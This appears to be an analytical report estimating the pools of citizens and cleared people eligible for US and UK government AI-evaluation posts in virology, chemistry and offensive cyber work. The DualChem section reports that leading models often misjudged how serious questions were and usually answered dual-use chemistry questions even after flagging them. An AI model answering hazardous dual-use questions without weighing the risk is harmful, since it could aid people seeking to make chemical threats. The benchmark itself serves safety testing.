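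About 44,450 people on temporary visas earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19, and 32,650 of them (73%) were living in the country in 2023, according to Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering*. For life scientists the rate was 71% both five and ten years after graduation, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024). In computing and mathematics it was 79% at five years and 63% at ten. Life scientists who stay for five years therefore seem to stay for at least ten, although the two figures come from different graduating classes. Stay rates count everyone living in the country, including people who have left science.

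A foreign graduate who stays in the United States must first get a green card, then usually spend five years as a permanent resident (three if married to a citizen) before becoming eligible for citizenship. Getting the green card can take two or three years for a well-published postdoc from Germany and far longer for one from India, because the law caps the share that can go to people from any one country. A reasonable estimate of the time from doctorate to citizenship is 8 to 15 years, with 10 as the middle guess.

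The number of naturalised virologists who graduated on visas is then

*v* × *s* × (30 − *w*) × *n*

where *v* is the number graduating on visas each year, *s* the stay rate, *w* the years from doctorate to citizenship and *n* the share of those who stay long enough and do naturalise. With *v* = 23, *s* = 0.71, *w* = 10 and *n* = 0.8, the answer is about 260. Setting *w* at 15 and *n* at 0.6 gives 150, and setting them at 8 and 0.9 gives 320.

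This method can be checked against microbiology and immunology as a whole. With classes held at their 2024 size, the same middle assumptions put citizens at 94% of people with American doctorates in those fields, compared with the survey figure of 93% given earlier for microbiological sciences. The two groups may not cover exactly the same degrees, and errors in the assumptions could cancel out, but the match is close enough to use the formula for virology, where it gives 91%.

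Of the 44,450 graduates on temporary visas, 15,800 came from China and 5,750 from India, according to NCSES's *Residence of 2017–19 U.S. S&E doctorate recipients on temporary visas*. In 2021, 88% of Chinese graduates were still in the United States after five years, against 71% of all visa holders. If those rates held for the 2017–19 graduates, more than two in five of those who stayed were Chinese. The naturalised part of the pool therefore probably includes many people who would be difficult to vet for foreign influence.

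### Citizens who could pass vetting

The table applies these steps to virology. The low column uses the pessimistic value at every step and the high column uses the optimistic one, so the true figure is unlikely to lie near either end.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens and permanent residents at graduation, thirty classes | 1,530 | 1,790 | 2,040 |
| Add graduates on visas who stayed and naturalised | 150 | 260 | 320 |
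| Add citizens with foreign doctorates | 150 | 230 | 320 |
| Citizens with virology doctorates | 1,830 | 2,280 | 2,680 |
| Keep those still in relevant work (40%, 55%, 70%) | 730 | 1,250 | 1,880 |
| Keep those who would pass vetting (80%, 89%, 96%) | 590 | 1,120 | 1,800 |

The third row assumes that virology has 23 foreign-trained scientists for every 100 trained in America, the ratio estimated above for life scientists generally. The pass rates are the earlier estimates for a field in which about 30% of citizens are naturalised, which is close to the share in life science once the foreign-trained are included.

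By the middle estimates, about 2,860 people with virology doctorates live in the United States, including those who have left the field. The citizenship requirement excludes a fifth of them, and vetting excludes 11% of the citizens still in relevant work.

The weakest assumption is the share of people still in relevant work. In 2023, NCSES counted 235,050 employed people with American doctorates in the life sciences, and 168,150 people with American doctorates in any subject who worked as life scientists. Some of the 168,150 trained in other subjects, which suggests that at most about 70% stay in the field. The share who still know how to work with dangerous viruses must be lower, because a virologist who now manages clinical trials for a drug company still counts as a life scientist. Raising the assumed share from 40% to 70% raises the middle estimate from about 810 to 1,420, while raising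 the pass rate from 80% to 96% raises it only from about 1,000 to 1,200.

The same steps applied to all of microbiology and immunology give about 14,000 clearable people, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The choice between the two groups changes the estimate about twelvefold.

### Whether a virology doctorate measures the right skill

The main argument for counting virologists is that understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous to work with, or hard to grow, depends largely on practical knowledge. Someone who has spent five years culturing viruses can judge whether a chatbot's advice would fix a failed experiment and write a question that a student with a search engine couldn't answer. Pandemic viruses are also among the gravest biological threats, so an evaluation team without a virologist would have an obvious gap.

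But a degree's title is a poor guide to who has that knowledge. Many virologists hold doctorates in microbiology, immunology, molecular biology or general biomedical science, depending on what their university calls its programme, and others are physicians or veterinarians without a PhD. Biological weapons also include bacteria, such as the one that causes anthrax, and toxins, such as botulinum and ricin. American universities awarded 91 doctorates in toxicology in 2024, the same number as in virology, and only 17 of the toxicology doctorates went to people on visas. Conversely, a specialist in tomato viruses may have a virology doctorate but know little about human pathogens.

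CAISI's conditions also favour a broader count. The lead biologist job requires only a bachelor's degree, and the foreign-born share of life scientists is smaller at lower degree levels. In 2021 it was 14.4% for those whose highest degree was a bachelor's, 26.9% for a master's and 46.6% for a doctorate. About 60% of foreign-born scientific and technical workers with degrees were citizens that year. If this rate holds at each level, about 94% of life scientists with a bachelor's, 89% with a master's and 81% with a doctorate meet the citizenship rule. Many people with defence or intelligence backgrounds have a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so the broader group probably also includes more people who already hold clearances.

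A virology doctorate is nearly irrelevant to the biological-models job, because NIST does not let applicants qualify through education. They need a year of research on biological AI. NIST's examples of this experience include numerous publications and, at the higher grade, having written a widely used benchmark or model. The nearest doctorates are in bioinformatics and computational biology. The biological-models job has no stated clearance requirement, but its citizenship rule excludes a larger share of American-trained candidates than the lead biologist job's does. An estimated 3,500 of the 4,500 recent graduates in the country are citizens, or 77%, compared with 91% for virology. The estimate counts only the last fifteen classes, since the field is young, and assumes that 207 citizens and permanent residents and 130 visa holders graduate each year, that 71% of the visa holders stay, and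 that citizenship takes ten years.

### People who already hold the clearance

The number of biologists with TS/SCI is unknown. In 2019, 1.38 million people were eligible at Top Secret, a little under 1% of the labour force. Biologists at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, or in the intelligence agencies, are much more likely to hold a clearance than the average worker, and university professors less so. If between 1% and 5% of citizens in relevant work hold TS/SCI, the middle figures give 13 to 63 people with virology doctorates, and about 150 to 770 across microbiology and immunology. The 5% is a guess, and it could be too low if biodefence employs more of the field than it seems to.

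NIST also requires experience in evaluating AI, which narrows the field further and can't be estimated from the doctorate figures. Companies and governments began serious testing of language models for biological risk only in about 2023, so few people have spent a year designing or interpreting such tests. If there are 200 to 500 of them in the United States, 80% are citizens, and 5% to 25% of those citizens hold TS/SCI, then between 8 and 100 people could apply. The estimate of 200 to 500 is the least certain of these figures because no survey counts these evaluators.

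If NIST instead accepted citizens who could get a clearance, between 128 (at the 80% pass rate) and 384 (at the 96% rate) of the same people could apply. The new lead would wait about five months on average for a Top Secret clearance before seeing the intelligence.

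## Chemists and the DualChem benchmark

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a San Francisco company that builds tests of AI systems for businesses and governments, published DualChem, a benchmark of AI risk in chemistry. Scale developed it with CAISSI (now short for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) under a research agreement they announced in February 2025. Scale asked the government which national-security subject to begin with, and it chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

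Scale's DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects that include molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. A legitimate chemist might ask these questions, but the answers could also help someone do harm. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of making a protein, where the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

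Scale ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark. They generally got about half of the dual-use questions right, and the best got about 67%. Their judgements of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered questions even after identifying them as dual-use. Sehwag expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. She also said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a chatbot. FedScoop describes no trial with novices, so the benchmark probably measures that gain only indirectly, through how accurately and how often the models answer.

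Experts curated the DualChem questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. FedScoop did not report how many chemists took part, or whether they had to be citizens or hold a clearance. The citizenship rule for federal jobs wouldn't apply to Scale's own staff and contractors, since they are not civil servants. Export controls might matter more. They exempt published information, but Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them. The exemption may therefore not cover the questions and their model answers, and Scale might need a licence to show some of them to a chemist on a work visa.

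Kevin Jablonka of Friedrich Schiller University Jena and his collaborators wrote more than 2,700 questions for ChemBench, an open benchmark for general chemistry, and had experts check each one. They compared large language models with 19 specialists, according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*. DualChem is less than a quarter of the size of ChemBench, so a few dozen chemists could plausibly have written and reviewed it.

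### Chemistry graduates by subfield

American universities awarded 2,738 doctorates in chemistry in 2024, thirty times as many as in virology. Of the 2,650 graduates who reported their citizenship or visa status, 1,015 (38%) held temporary visas and 1,635 were citizens or permanent residents. Depending on the status of the other 88, temporary visa holders made up between 37% and 40% of all graduates.

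The share of chemistry doctorates earned by visa holders has also been fairly steady. Under a wider definition of chemistry, which covers 3,031 doctorates in 2024, visa holders were 41% of those reporting their citizenship status in 2014 and 39% in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and citizenship status*. Small movements over the decade mean little because NCSES changed its list of fields in 2021.

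The figures vary much more between subfields than between years. The last column below estimates what share of American-trained chemists still in the country are citizens. It assumes thirty graduating classes of equal size and uses the virology estimate's middle assumptions about staying and naturalising.

| Field of doctorate, 2024 | Recipients | Temporary visa holders | Citizens and permanent residents | Visa share of those reporting | Estimated citizens in the workforce |
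|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic chemistry | 297 | 86 | 211 | 29% | 90% |
| Organic chemistry | 519 | 177 | 341 | 34% | 87% |
| Analytical chemistry | 363 | 139 | 221 | 39% | 86% |
| Theoretical and computational chemistry | 207 | 111 | 92 | 55% | 78% |
| All chemistry | 2,738 | 1,015 | 1,635 | 38% | 86% |
| Medicinal and pharmaceutical chemistry | 88 | 41 | 44 | 48% | 81% |
| Chemical engineering | 850 | 378 | 433 | 47% | 82% |
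| Toxicology | 91 | 17 | 70 | 20% | 93% |

Medicinal chemists design molecules that act on the body, chemical engineers know how to make compounds in quantity, and toxicologists know what a given dose does to a person. All three could help with a chemical test, although NCSES classes their fields outside chemistry.

The subfield matters because DualChem covers different kinds of chemistry. Organic and inorganic chemists are well suited to judge whether a synthesis procedure would work. Computational and medicinal chemists are better suited to molecular design, which involves predicting a compound's properties before it is made. A citizens-only rule would therefore remove more of the chemists who could write the design questions than of those who could write the synthesis questions.

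The 26-point gap between inorganic and computational graduates narrows to about 11 points in the workforce, because some visa holders leave and many of the rest naturalise. It is wider among younger chemists. For the last fifteen classes alone, the same assumptions give 84% citizens in inorganic chemistry and 66% in computational chemistry. Employers who want chemists with AI experience will probably recruit mostly from these classes.

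The table can't show exactly how many people work in each subfield, because 645 of the 2,738 doctorates were in "chemistry, general", a category that doesn't identify the graduate's specialty. Organic and inorganic chemists make up 30% of all chemistry graduates if no general chemists count as synthesis specialists, and 42% if the general and unclassified chemists are spread across the subfields in the same proportions as the others.

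Of these fields, toxicology has the highest share of US citizens, but it is also one of the smallest. Thirty graduating classes of the present size would contain about 2,300 citizens, including those who have since left the field.

### Chemists at work

According to NCSES, 40.8% of doctoral physical and related scientists working in the United States in 2021 were foreign-born, a smaller share than among life scientists. This group includes physicists and earth scientists as well as chemists, but it is a reasonable stand-in for chemists because the share of its 2024 graduates on visas, 39%, was almost the same as in chemistry alone.

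NCSES counted 56,700 native-born citizens, 18,600 naturalised citizens, 8,900 permanent residents and 4,150 temporary residents with American doctorates working as physical and related scientists in 2023. Of these 88,350 people, 85% were citizens, close to the 86% in the graduate figures for chemistry.

The method used for life scientists gives an estimate of about 7,400 additional scientists with foreign doctorates, or 12,500 if the foreign-born share rose by three percentage points between 2021 and 2023. That is 8 to 14 foreign-trained physical scientists for every 100 trained in America, compared with about 23 in the life sciences.

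Chemistry accounts for 42% of the doctorates that universities awarded in the physical and earth sciences in 2024. Applying that share to the 88,350 and adding 11 foreign-trained chemists for every 100 gives about 41,000 doctoral chemists at work. The range is 33,000 to 50,000 because chemists may make up 35% to 50% of the people who still work as physical scientists. Unlike the virology figure, this estimate already excludes people who have moved into other occupations, but it also excludes some who should be counted, such as chemists who work for drug companies as medical scientists.

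About 81% of the 41,000 chemists are citizens if 40% of the foreign-trained ones are, the rate assumed for life scientists. The middle estimate for synthesis is 15,000 organic and inorganic chemists, of whom about 12,000 are citizens. For computational chemistry, it is 3,700 chemists, of whom about 2,800 are citizens. The citizenship rule removes about a sixth of the synthesis pool and a quarter of the computational pool.

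### Chemistry degrees and chemical weapons

General chemists have much relevant knowledge. Mustard and nerve agents are organic compounds, and someone who has spent years making organic compounds can tell a workable procedure from one that would fail. A commenter on the LessWrong post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* argues that many harmful compounds wouldn't necessarily count as chemical weapons, but accepts that chemical threats, unlike infections, are limited by how much someone makes and releases. Judging that limit takes knowledge of production, which a chemical engineer is more likely to have than an academic chemist.

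But a doctorate doesn't teach what separates a toxic compound from a usable weapon, such as how long an agent keeps in storage or how earlier state programmes failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows work with the most dangerous agents only in limited quantities and for purposes such as medicine and protection, so few university chemists have handled one. Most of the people with that experience work or used to work in defence laboratories such as the US Army's chemical research centre at Edgewood in Maryland, in programmes that destroyed old stockpiles, or for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects countries to check that they comply with the treaty.

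Weapons experience matters most for the severity ratings in DualChem. Scale compared the models' ratings with experts' ratings, and a chemist who has never worked on weapons might rate a question as harmless because nothing in the published literature connects it to a weapon. A few people with weapons experience could check the experts' ratings without writing any of the 600 questions.

*EAIRA* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI models as research assistants, describes CHEMRISK, a smaller open benchmark developed with experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The questions concern the density of crystals and the heat released or absorbed when a compound forms, which are ordinary physical properties that help to predict how an explosive will perform. In early results GPT-4o and o1, models from 2024, each scored 0.6 on the molecular synthesis tasks. Because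 CHEMRISK is about explosives, Livermore's involvement is little evidence of how many chemists know about poisons.

These employers have different nationality rules. The Army's civilian chemists are federal employees, so they must nearly always be citizens. Livermore's staff work for a contractor, so the civil service rule doesn't cover them, but they still need citizenship for regular access to classified work. The OPCW recruits from its member countries. A former inspector from Brazil or Poland who now lives in Maryland might know more about chemical weapons than almost any American chemist and still be unable to take a cleared federal job.

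### An open benchmark and a cleared post

CAISSI's lead biologist post can serve as the cleared case, because it covers chemical and biological testing and accepts a chemistry degree. The open case is a benchmark like DualChem with no nationality rule. The first three rows of the table use the chemist numbers above, citizenship shares of 78%, 81% and 83%, and the earlier vetting pass rates of 80%, 89% and 96%.

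| Who may do the work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doctoral chemist at work in the United States | 33,000 | 41,000 | 50,000 |
| Citizens | 26,000 | 33,000 | 42,000 |
| Citizens who would pass vetting | 21,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Citizens who already hold TS/SCI (1%, 3%, 5%) | 260 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Chemists with chemical-weapons experience who already hold TS/SCI | 30 | 175 | 750 |

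The last row rests on two guesses. The first is that 300 to 1,500 doctoral chemists in the country (middle figure 700) have worked on chemical weapons. The second is that 10% to 50% of them (middle figure 25%) hold TS/SCI, since much defence laboratory work needs only a Secret clearance. The row has no step for citizenship because employers have already applied that rule to most of these people. Moving either guess from its low end to its high end changes the answer fivefold, far more than any uncertainty about citizenship would.

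By the middle estimates, an open benchmark could draw on more than 200 times as many chemists as a cleared post that also requires weapons experience. Citizenship accounts for very little of this gap, since four in five chemists meet that requirement, and vetting removes only about one in nine of those. Requiring applicants to already hold TS/SCI clearance cuts the pool about thirtyfold, and requiring weapons experience cuts it nearly sixfold again.

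An employer willing to wait for vetting could consider most of the 700 chemists with weapons experience instead of 175. If it also trained people in weapons matters after hiring them, it could consider any of 30,000 citizens. It could also consider chemists without doctorates. Only 10.3% of physical scientists whose highest degree is a bachelor's are foreign-born, as are 24.9% of those whose highest degree is a master's. If 60% of the foreign-born at each level are citizens, 96% of the bachelor's group and 90% of the master's group meet the citizenship rule. Some of the people who ran the Army's stockpile destruction presumably have such degrees, and neither the doctoral surveys nor the last row of the table includes them.

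## A US government cyber evaluator

CAISI advertised on USAJOBS for an expert on how well AI models can break into computers and networks. Applicants "must possess a current TS/SCI clearance" because the duties require classified intelligence from the start. CAISI set the same clearance condition for its lead biologist.

The person hired compares what a model can do with what real attackers do, from finding flaws in software (vulnerability research) to writing code that exploits them (exploit development). They also make sure the tests reflect the threats the government worries about most, and turn technical results into briefings for senior officials.

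Applicants need a bachelor's degree in computer science, or another bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing, including calculus. They also need a year of offensive cyber work at grade GS-12 or GS-14 or the equivalent, such as vulnerability analysis, exploit development or reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its original code). Unpaid work counts, so someone who hunts for software flaws as a hobby could in principle meet the experience requirement. Unlike the lead biologist, the cyber expert doesn't need experience of evaluating AI.

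### Being cleared and being clearable

Other CAISI posts are open to more people. CAISI advertised for a member of technical staff on its Frontier Assessment team to build and run evaluations of American and foreign models, and to work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The conditions of employment and the qualifications don't include a clearance, and applicants can qualify only through experience, not education. If the work later required access to secrets, CAISI would have to sponsor the person for a clearance after hiring. Many security agencies routinely sponsor candidates by making job offers that depend on passing vetting. CISA's queue of about 250 prospective hires is an example.

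The two kinds of post need different calculations. When an agency sponsors people for clearance after choosing them, the pool is everyone with the skill, multiplied by the share who are citizens and then by the share of citizens who would pass vetting. When it requires a current clearance, the pool is a direct count of people who have the skill and are already cleared. Those people are all citizens who have passed vetting, so multiplying by either share would make the count too low.

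The middle estimate below is that 2,700 people hold TS/SCI and meet the other conditions of the cyber post. Suppose another 10,000 citizens (an invented figure) have the same skills and degrees but no clearance. If CAISI sponsored people for clearance after hiring them, it could consider between 10,700 and 12,300 candidates, depending on whether 80% or 96% of the uncleared group would pass vetting. Because it requires applicants to hold TS/SCI already, it can consider only 2,700, whatever the pass rate.

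The size of the cleared pool depends more on the number of classified cyber jobs than on the pass rate, because employers have to sponsor every clearance. The pass rate affects the pool only slowly, through the people who enter and leave it each year.

Recruiters usually call a clearance "active" while its holder is using it, and "current" if the holder left cleared work recently enough, normally within two years, to have it reinstated without a new investigation. CAISI doesn't define "current", but if it uses the recruiters' meaning, the pool includes some people who have recently left the military or a contractor.

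The alternative would take CAISI some time. The wait for a first Top Secret clearance averages about five months, which would use up about a tenth of a four-year appointment. CAISI does not offer extensions beyond four years for this post without a new competition.

### What the official counts cover

There is no official count of cleared people who can find or exploit software vulnerabilities. The nearest figures come from GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit of the Pentagon's cyber units. GAO found 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors in 434 organisations at the end of 2024.

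Most of the 60,763 people GAO counted don't do anything like the work CAISI needs. The count includes everyone assigned to a cyber unit, whatever their job, and the Pentagon's definition of cyber operations includes running and maintaining its own networks. A third of them belong to Air Force communications squadrons, which mainly run and maintain networks.

Units under Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations, have 14,542 staff and 6,285 contractors. The teams within them that carry out the command's main missions have 5,113 staff and 87 contractors. Some of these teams attack foreign networks and others defend American ones, and GAO doesn't divide the staff between the two. The attacking teams presumably include analysts and planners who have never written an exploit. If half of the 5,200 people on these teams work on offence and one in five of those does hands-on technical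 work, about 520 have the right experience.

The audit also leaves out a large part of the cleared workforce. All but eight of the 60,763 staff it counts are in units under Cyber Command, units the armed services keep for themselves, the regional commands, or network-protection offices outside the services. The only obvious place for the National Security Agency's employees is among the 562 staff of those offices, so the total apparently omits nearly all of the agency's hackers. GAO also left out special operations units, whose numbers are classified, and people who do cyber work in units set up for something else. The Navy alone has more than 3,000 such positions aboard its ships.

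The Pentagon is labelling each cyber job with a standard code for the type of work, which could in principle produce a better number. GAO had to ask the units directly because it found the labelling incomplete and inconsistent.

Data on civilian agencies are worse. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) reports that most of the agencies it reviewed lacked good information on their cyber staff. According to FedScoop, 22 of 23 agencies had partial or no data on the size and cost of their cyber contractor workforce. This matters because contractors employ many of the people who would qualify.

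### An estimate from recruiters' data

The only broad survey of what cleared people do for a living is *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The company invited cleared people to fill in an online questionnaire between September and December 2025. Of 27,963 participants, it kept 11,533 after removing active-duty military, people without a clearance or a job, and incomplete answers. Eight per cent of these worked in IT security.

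ODNI's 2019 report doesn't give the number of people with Top Secret access who also have SCI, but the ClearanceJobs survey can be used to estimate the share. In its sample, 34% held a Pentagon TS/SCI clearance and 14% held a Pentagon Top Secret clearance without SCI, so about 71% of the Pentagon's Top Secret holders in the sample also had SCI.

ODNI counted 1,251,958 people with Top Secret access in October 2019, of whom 472,576 worked for contractors. The low column of the table applies the ClearanceJobs percentages only to the contractors, who made up 68% of the survey's respondents. The high column applies the percentages to everyone with Top Secret access, including soldiers, whom the survey excluded. The middle column starts from the midpoint of the two headcounts.

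| Step | Low | Middle | High | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with Top Secret access | 473,000 | 862,000 | 1,252,000 | Government count, 2019 |
| Keep those who also have SCI (71%) | 335,000 | 611,000 | 887,000 | Recruiter's survey |
| Keep those in IT security (8%) | 27,000 | 49,000 | 71,000 | Recruiter's survey |
| Keep those with offensive skills (5%, 10%, 20%) | 1,300 | 4,900 | 14,200 | Guess |
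| Keep those with a qualifying degree (40%, 55%, 70%) | 540 | 2,700 | 9,900 | Guess, with a ceiling from the recruiter's survey |

The cleared pool for the cyber post is therefore somewhere between about 500 and 10,000 people, with 2,700 as the middle estimate.

The weakest input is the share of security workers with offensive skills. Most people in IT security monitor networks, manage access or check that systems comply with the rules, and no source gives the share who look for vulnerabilities or write exploits. Changing the guess from 5% to 20%, with every other input at its middle value, raises the estimate from about 1,300 to 5,400.

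The recruiter's figures could be wrong in either direction. People who visit a job site may differ from those who don't, and the most secretive employers probably discourage their staff from answering surveys about their clearances. The 8% is also an average across all clearance levels, and security workers may be more common among people with TS/SCI. Some exploit developers will have described themselves as software engineers, a separate category with 7% of respondents, so counting only "IT security" misses them.

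About 70% of respondents have at least a bachelor's degree in any subject, but CAISI accepts only degrees with enough mathematics and computing. The degree requirement may be an obstacle for enlisted members of the military, some of whom learn to attack networks in service schools rather than at university.

The official counts offer a rough check on the middle estimate, which is 4,900 people with offensive skills before the degree condition is applied. If about 500 of them are in Cyber Command's mission teams, the other 4,400 would have to work elsewhere in the command, in the intelligence agencies, in law enforcement or for contractors. That seems plausible, since the intelligence agencies do much of the country's hacking, but no public figure confirms it.

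Even the low estimate is far larger than the pool for the lead biologist, which was between 8 and 100 people. Both posts have the same clearance condition. The cyber pool is larger because governments have employed people to break into computers for decades, so a cleared workforce with the right experience already exists, whereas testing AI models for biological risk is new.

Not everyone in the pool would apply. In the ClearanceJobs survey, 78% of respondents were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year, but a job site attracts people who are thinking of moving. Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia account for 38% of respondents. If the same share holds for the 2,700, about 1,000 of them live near Washington, where CAISI placed the lead biologist. Pay may not be much of an obstacle, because cleared IT security workers reported average total pay of $142,823, well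 within the salary range for the lead biologist, whose post was at equivalent grades.

### The missing row for computer security

The doctoral data used for biologists and chemists are much less useful here. NCSES lists hundreds of fields in its table of 2024 doctorates, but computer security isn't one of them. The closest fields are computer science, and computer systems networking and telecommunications.

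| Field of doctorate, 2024 | Recipients | Temporary visa holders | Citizens and permanent residents | Did not report | Visa share of all | Visa share of those reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1,772 | 1,025 | 655 | 92 | 58% | 61% |
| Networking and telecommunications | 93 | 60 | 32 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| All computer and information sciences | 2,595 | 1,498 | 964 | 133 | 58% | 61% |

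Visa holders received 1,025 of the 1,772 computer science doctorates, or 58%. Among the 1,680 recipients who reported their citizenship, the share was 61%.

The lower figure, 58%, is correct only if none of the 92 non-respondents hold visas, which is unlikely in a field where most graduates do. The higher figure, 61%, is correct if non-respondents hold visas at the same rate as respondents. If all 92 held visas, the share would be 63%, which is the upper limit. The estimates here use 61%, calculated in the same way as the figures for virology and chemistry.

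Both methods are in use. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates*, an article from a Washington think tank, puts temporary visa holders at 58% of 2024 doctorates in computer and information sciences, and citizens and permanent residents at 37%. The remaining 5% are non-respondents. Subtracting 58% from 100% would give 42%, which counts every non-respondent as a citizen or permanent resident.

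The problem is worse in surveys with more missing answers, such as the Computing Research Association's (CRA) annual survey of university computing departments. In 2025 it counted 16,989 doctoral students in computer science, of whom 9,714 were nonresidents (international students), 4,930 were residents, and 2,345 had an unknown status. CRA publishes the nonresident share as 57.2% in one table and 69.8% in another. The 69.8% figure is too high for this purpose because its total excludes both the students of unknown status and 734 residents whose race or ethnicity the departments didn't report. Among all students whose residency is known, the nonresident share is 66%.

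Slides from CAE Community (2025), a network of colleges with government-recognised cybersecurity programmes, give two rough counts of security doctorates. Federal education statistics for 2022 show 118 research doctorates with a security title, from only seven universities. CRA's survey shows 79 computing doctorates with a specialty in security, about 4% of the 1,883 it recorded. Of these 79, 51 went into industry and 28 into mostly teaching-related jobs.

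One count goes by the title of the degree and the other by the graduate's specialty, and some people probably appear in both. The annual number of security doctorates is therefore between 118, if the larger count contains everyone in the smaller one, and 197, if nobody is in both. Neither count includes citizenship data. If citizens and permanent residents earn the same share of doctorates in security as in computer science, they earn between 46 and 77 security doctorates each year.

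### Whether doctorates matter for this post

Fifteen graduating classes of that size would contain roughly 900 to 1,500 people who are now citizens, including visa holders who stayed and naturalised. This range uses the ten-year stay rate for computing and the virology estimate's middle assumptions about naturalisation, and ignores the few permanent residents who have not yet become citizens. Earlier classes were probably smaller, so the real number is likely lower. If a fifth of these people held TS/SCI, a generous guess for a group that goes mostly into industry and teaching, that would be 180 to 300 people, or about 7% to 11% of the middle estimate of 2,700.

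Evidence on practitioners suggests that the lower end is closer. In the ClearanceJobs survey, 36% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and only a few per cent had a doctorate. The survey covers every cleared occupation, and vulnerability researchers may be better educated than average. But 55% of respondents held a professional certificate, which suggests that employers value shorter, practical training alongside degrees.

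The high share of visa holders among computing doctorates therefore hardly matters for the cyber post. It would matter if CAISI wanted researchers to invent new testing methods, because academic specialists in that work are disproportionately foreign. It matters much less for hiring people who know how attackers operate, since many of them learned on the job.

The doctoral figures would overstate the effect of the citizenship rule, even for a post that sponsored a clearance after hiring. In 2023, 20% of science and engineering workers whose highest degree was a bachelor's were foreign-born, compared with 39% of those with a master's and 46% of those with a doctorate, according to National Science Board figures that Agarwal cites in *America's STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*. If 55% of the foreign-born at each level are citizens, the rule excludes about 9% of the bachelor's group,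 18% of the master's group and 21% of the doctoral group.

Computing has a larger foreign-born share than science and engineering as a whole. Agarwal gives a share of 49% among computer and mathematical scientists with master's degrees, and the share among those with doctorates was 57%. If 55% of foreign-born workers are again assumed to be citizens, citizens make up about 78% of the master's group and about 74% of the doctoral group. The article has no matching figure for computing workers with only a bachelor's degree, the group closest to CAISI's minimum requirement, but their foreign-born share is probably well below 49%.

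Federal scholarships also steer citizens towards this work. The National Science Foundation's CyberCorps Scholarship for Service pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for a period of government employment. It accepts citizens and permanent residents, though permanent residents can't take a job like CAISI's until they naturalise. The Pentagon's similar Cyber Service Academy accepts only citizens who can get a clearance. Students on visas, who earn three in five computer science doctorates, can't join either programme.

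Graduates of either scholarship program are not immediately eligible for the CAISI post. They would first need an agency or contractor to sponsor them for a TS/SCI clearance, and then a year of offensive cyber work at the right grade.

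## A British government virologist

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a virologist in August 2026 and set very different conditions from CAISI's. According to the advertisement, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed on 6 September, the virologist will help design tests of what AI models can do with pathogens. The virologist will also judge whether a model's answers are scientifically meaningful or merely sound plausible, and explain the results to senior officials.

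Applicants need a doctorate in virology or a related subject, such as microbiology or molecular biology, or equivalent practical experience. They also need experience assessing how new technologies, preferably including AI, could be misused in biology. CAISI, by contrast, required its lead biologist to have a year of experience evaluating AI models.

AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality for the post, but applicants must already be based in the UK. Appointment depends on passing the Security Check (SC), for which applicants should normally have lived in the country for the past five years. The virologist must then go through Developed Vetting (DV), which typically requires around ten years of residence.

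AISI sponsors both clearances and treats an existing one only as an advantage. National policy, set out in the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), is that employers should not expect applicants to be cleared already unless a post is short-term and urgent. A British employer would therefore need special justification to require a current clearance, as CAISI does with TS/SCI.

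The application form asks whether candidates are citizens of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance. AISI does not explain how it uses the answer. Citizens of allied countries may be easier to vet, or to clear for intelligence the five share.

### How AISI's conditions have varied

AISI's earlier chemical and biological posts were less open. The AI Safety Institute's *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models* post was open only to UK nationals because it was "reserved", the civil service term for jobs closed to foreigners. The advert uses the name the institute dropped in February 2025, although a job site still had a copy that September.

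In October 2025 AISI advertised for a scientist to work on risk thresholds and safeguards. It said in the advertisement, *Research scientist*, that it often encouraged applicants of any nationality, but that this role needed someone who could meet the criteria for DV, "which is largely restricted to UK nationals". Less than a year later it advertised for the virologist without that restriction, though the post still requires DV. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* has the same closing date and terms as the virologist post.

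Two other AISI pages, as of November 2026, give different residence periods. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute says that SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence and DV at least ten. *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* is a standing invitation to scientists who see no suitable vacancy. It requires DV for every post in the chemical and biological team and asks for residence in five of the last ten years, including twelve consecutive months.

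| AISI page | Nationality | Residence for SC | Residence for DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lead (older advert) | UK nationals only | Not given | Not given |
| Research scientist, October 2025 | Largely UK nationals | Not given | Not given |
| Virologist, August 2026 | Possibly any | 5 years | About 10 years |
| Careers page, November 2026 | Almost any, for technical jobs | 2 years or more | 10 years or more |
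| Expression of interest, November 2026 | Possibly any | Not given | 5 of the last 10 years |

### What the official guidance supports

AISI's adverts refer applicants to *National security vetting*, a government web page last updated in September 2024. It lists the checks at each clearance level but gives no residence period or nationality rule, so an applicant can't use it to tell which of AISI's figures is right.

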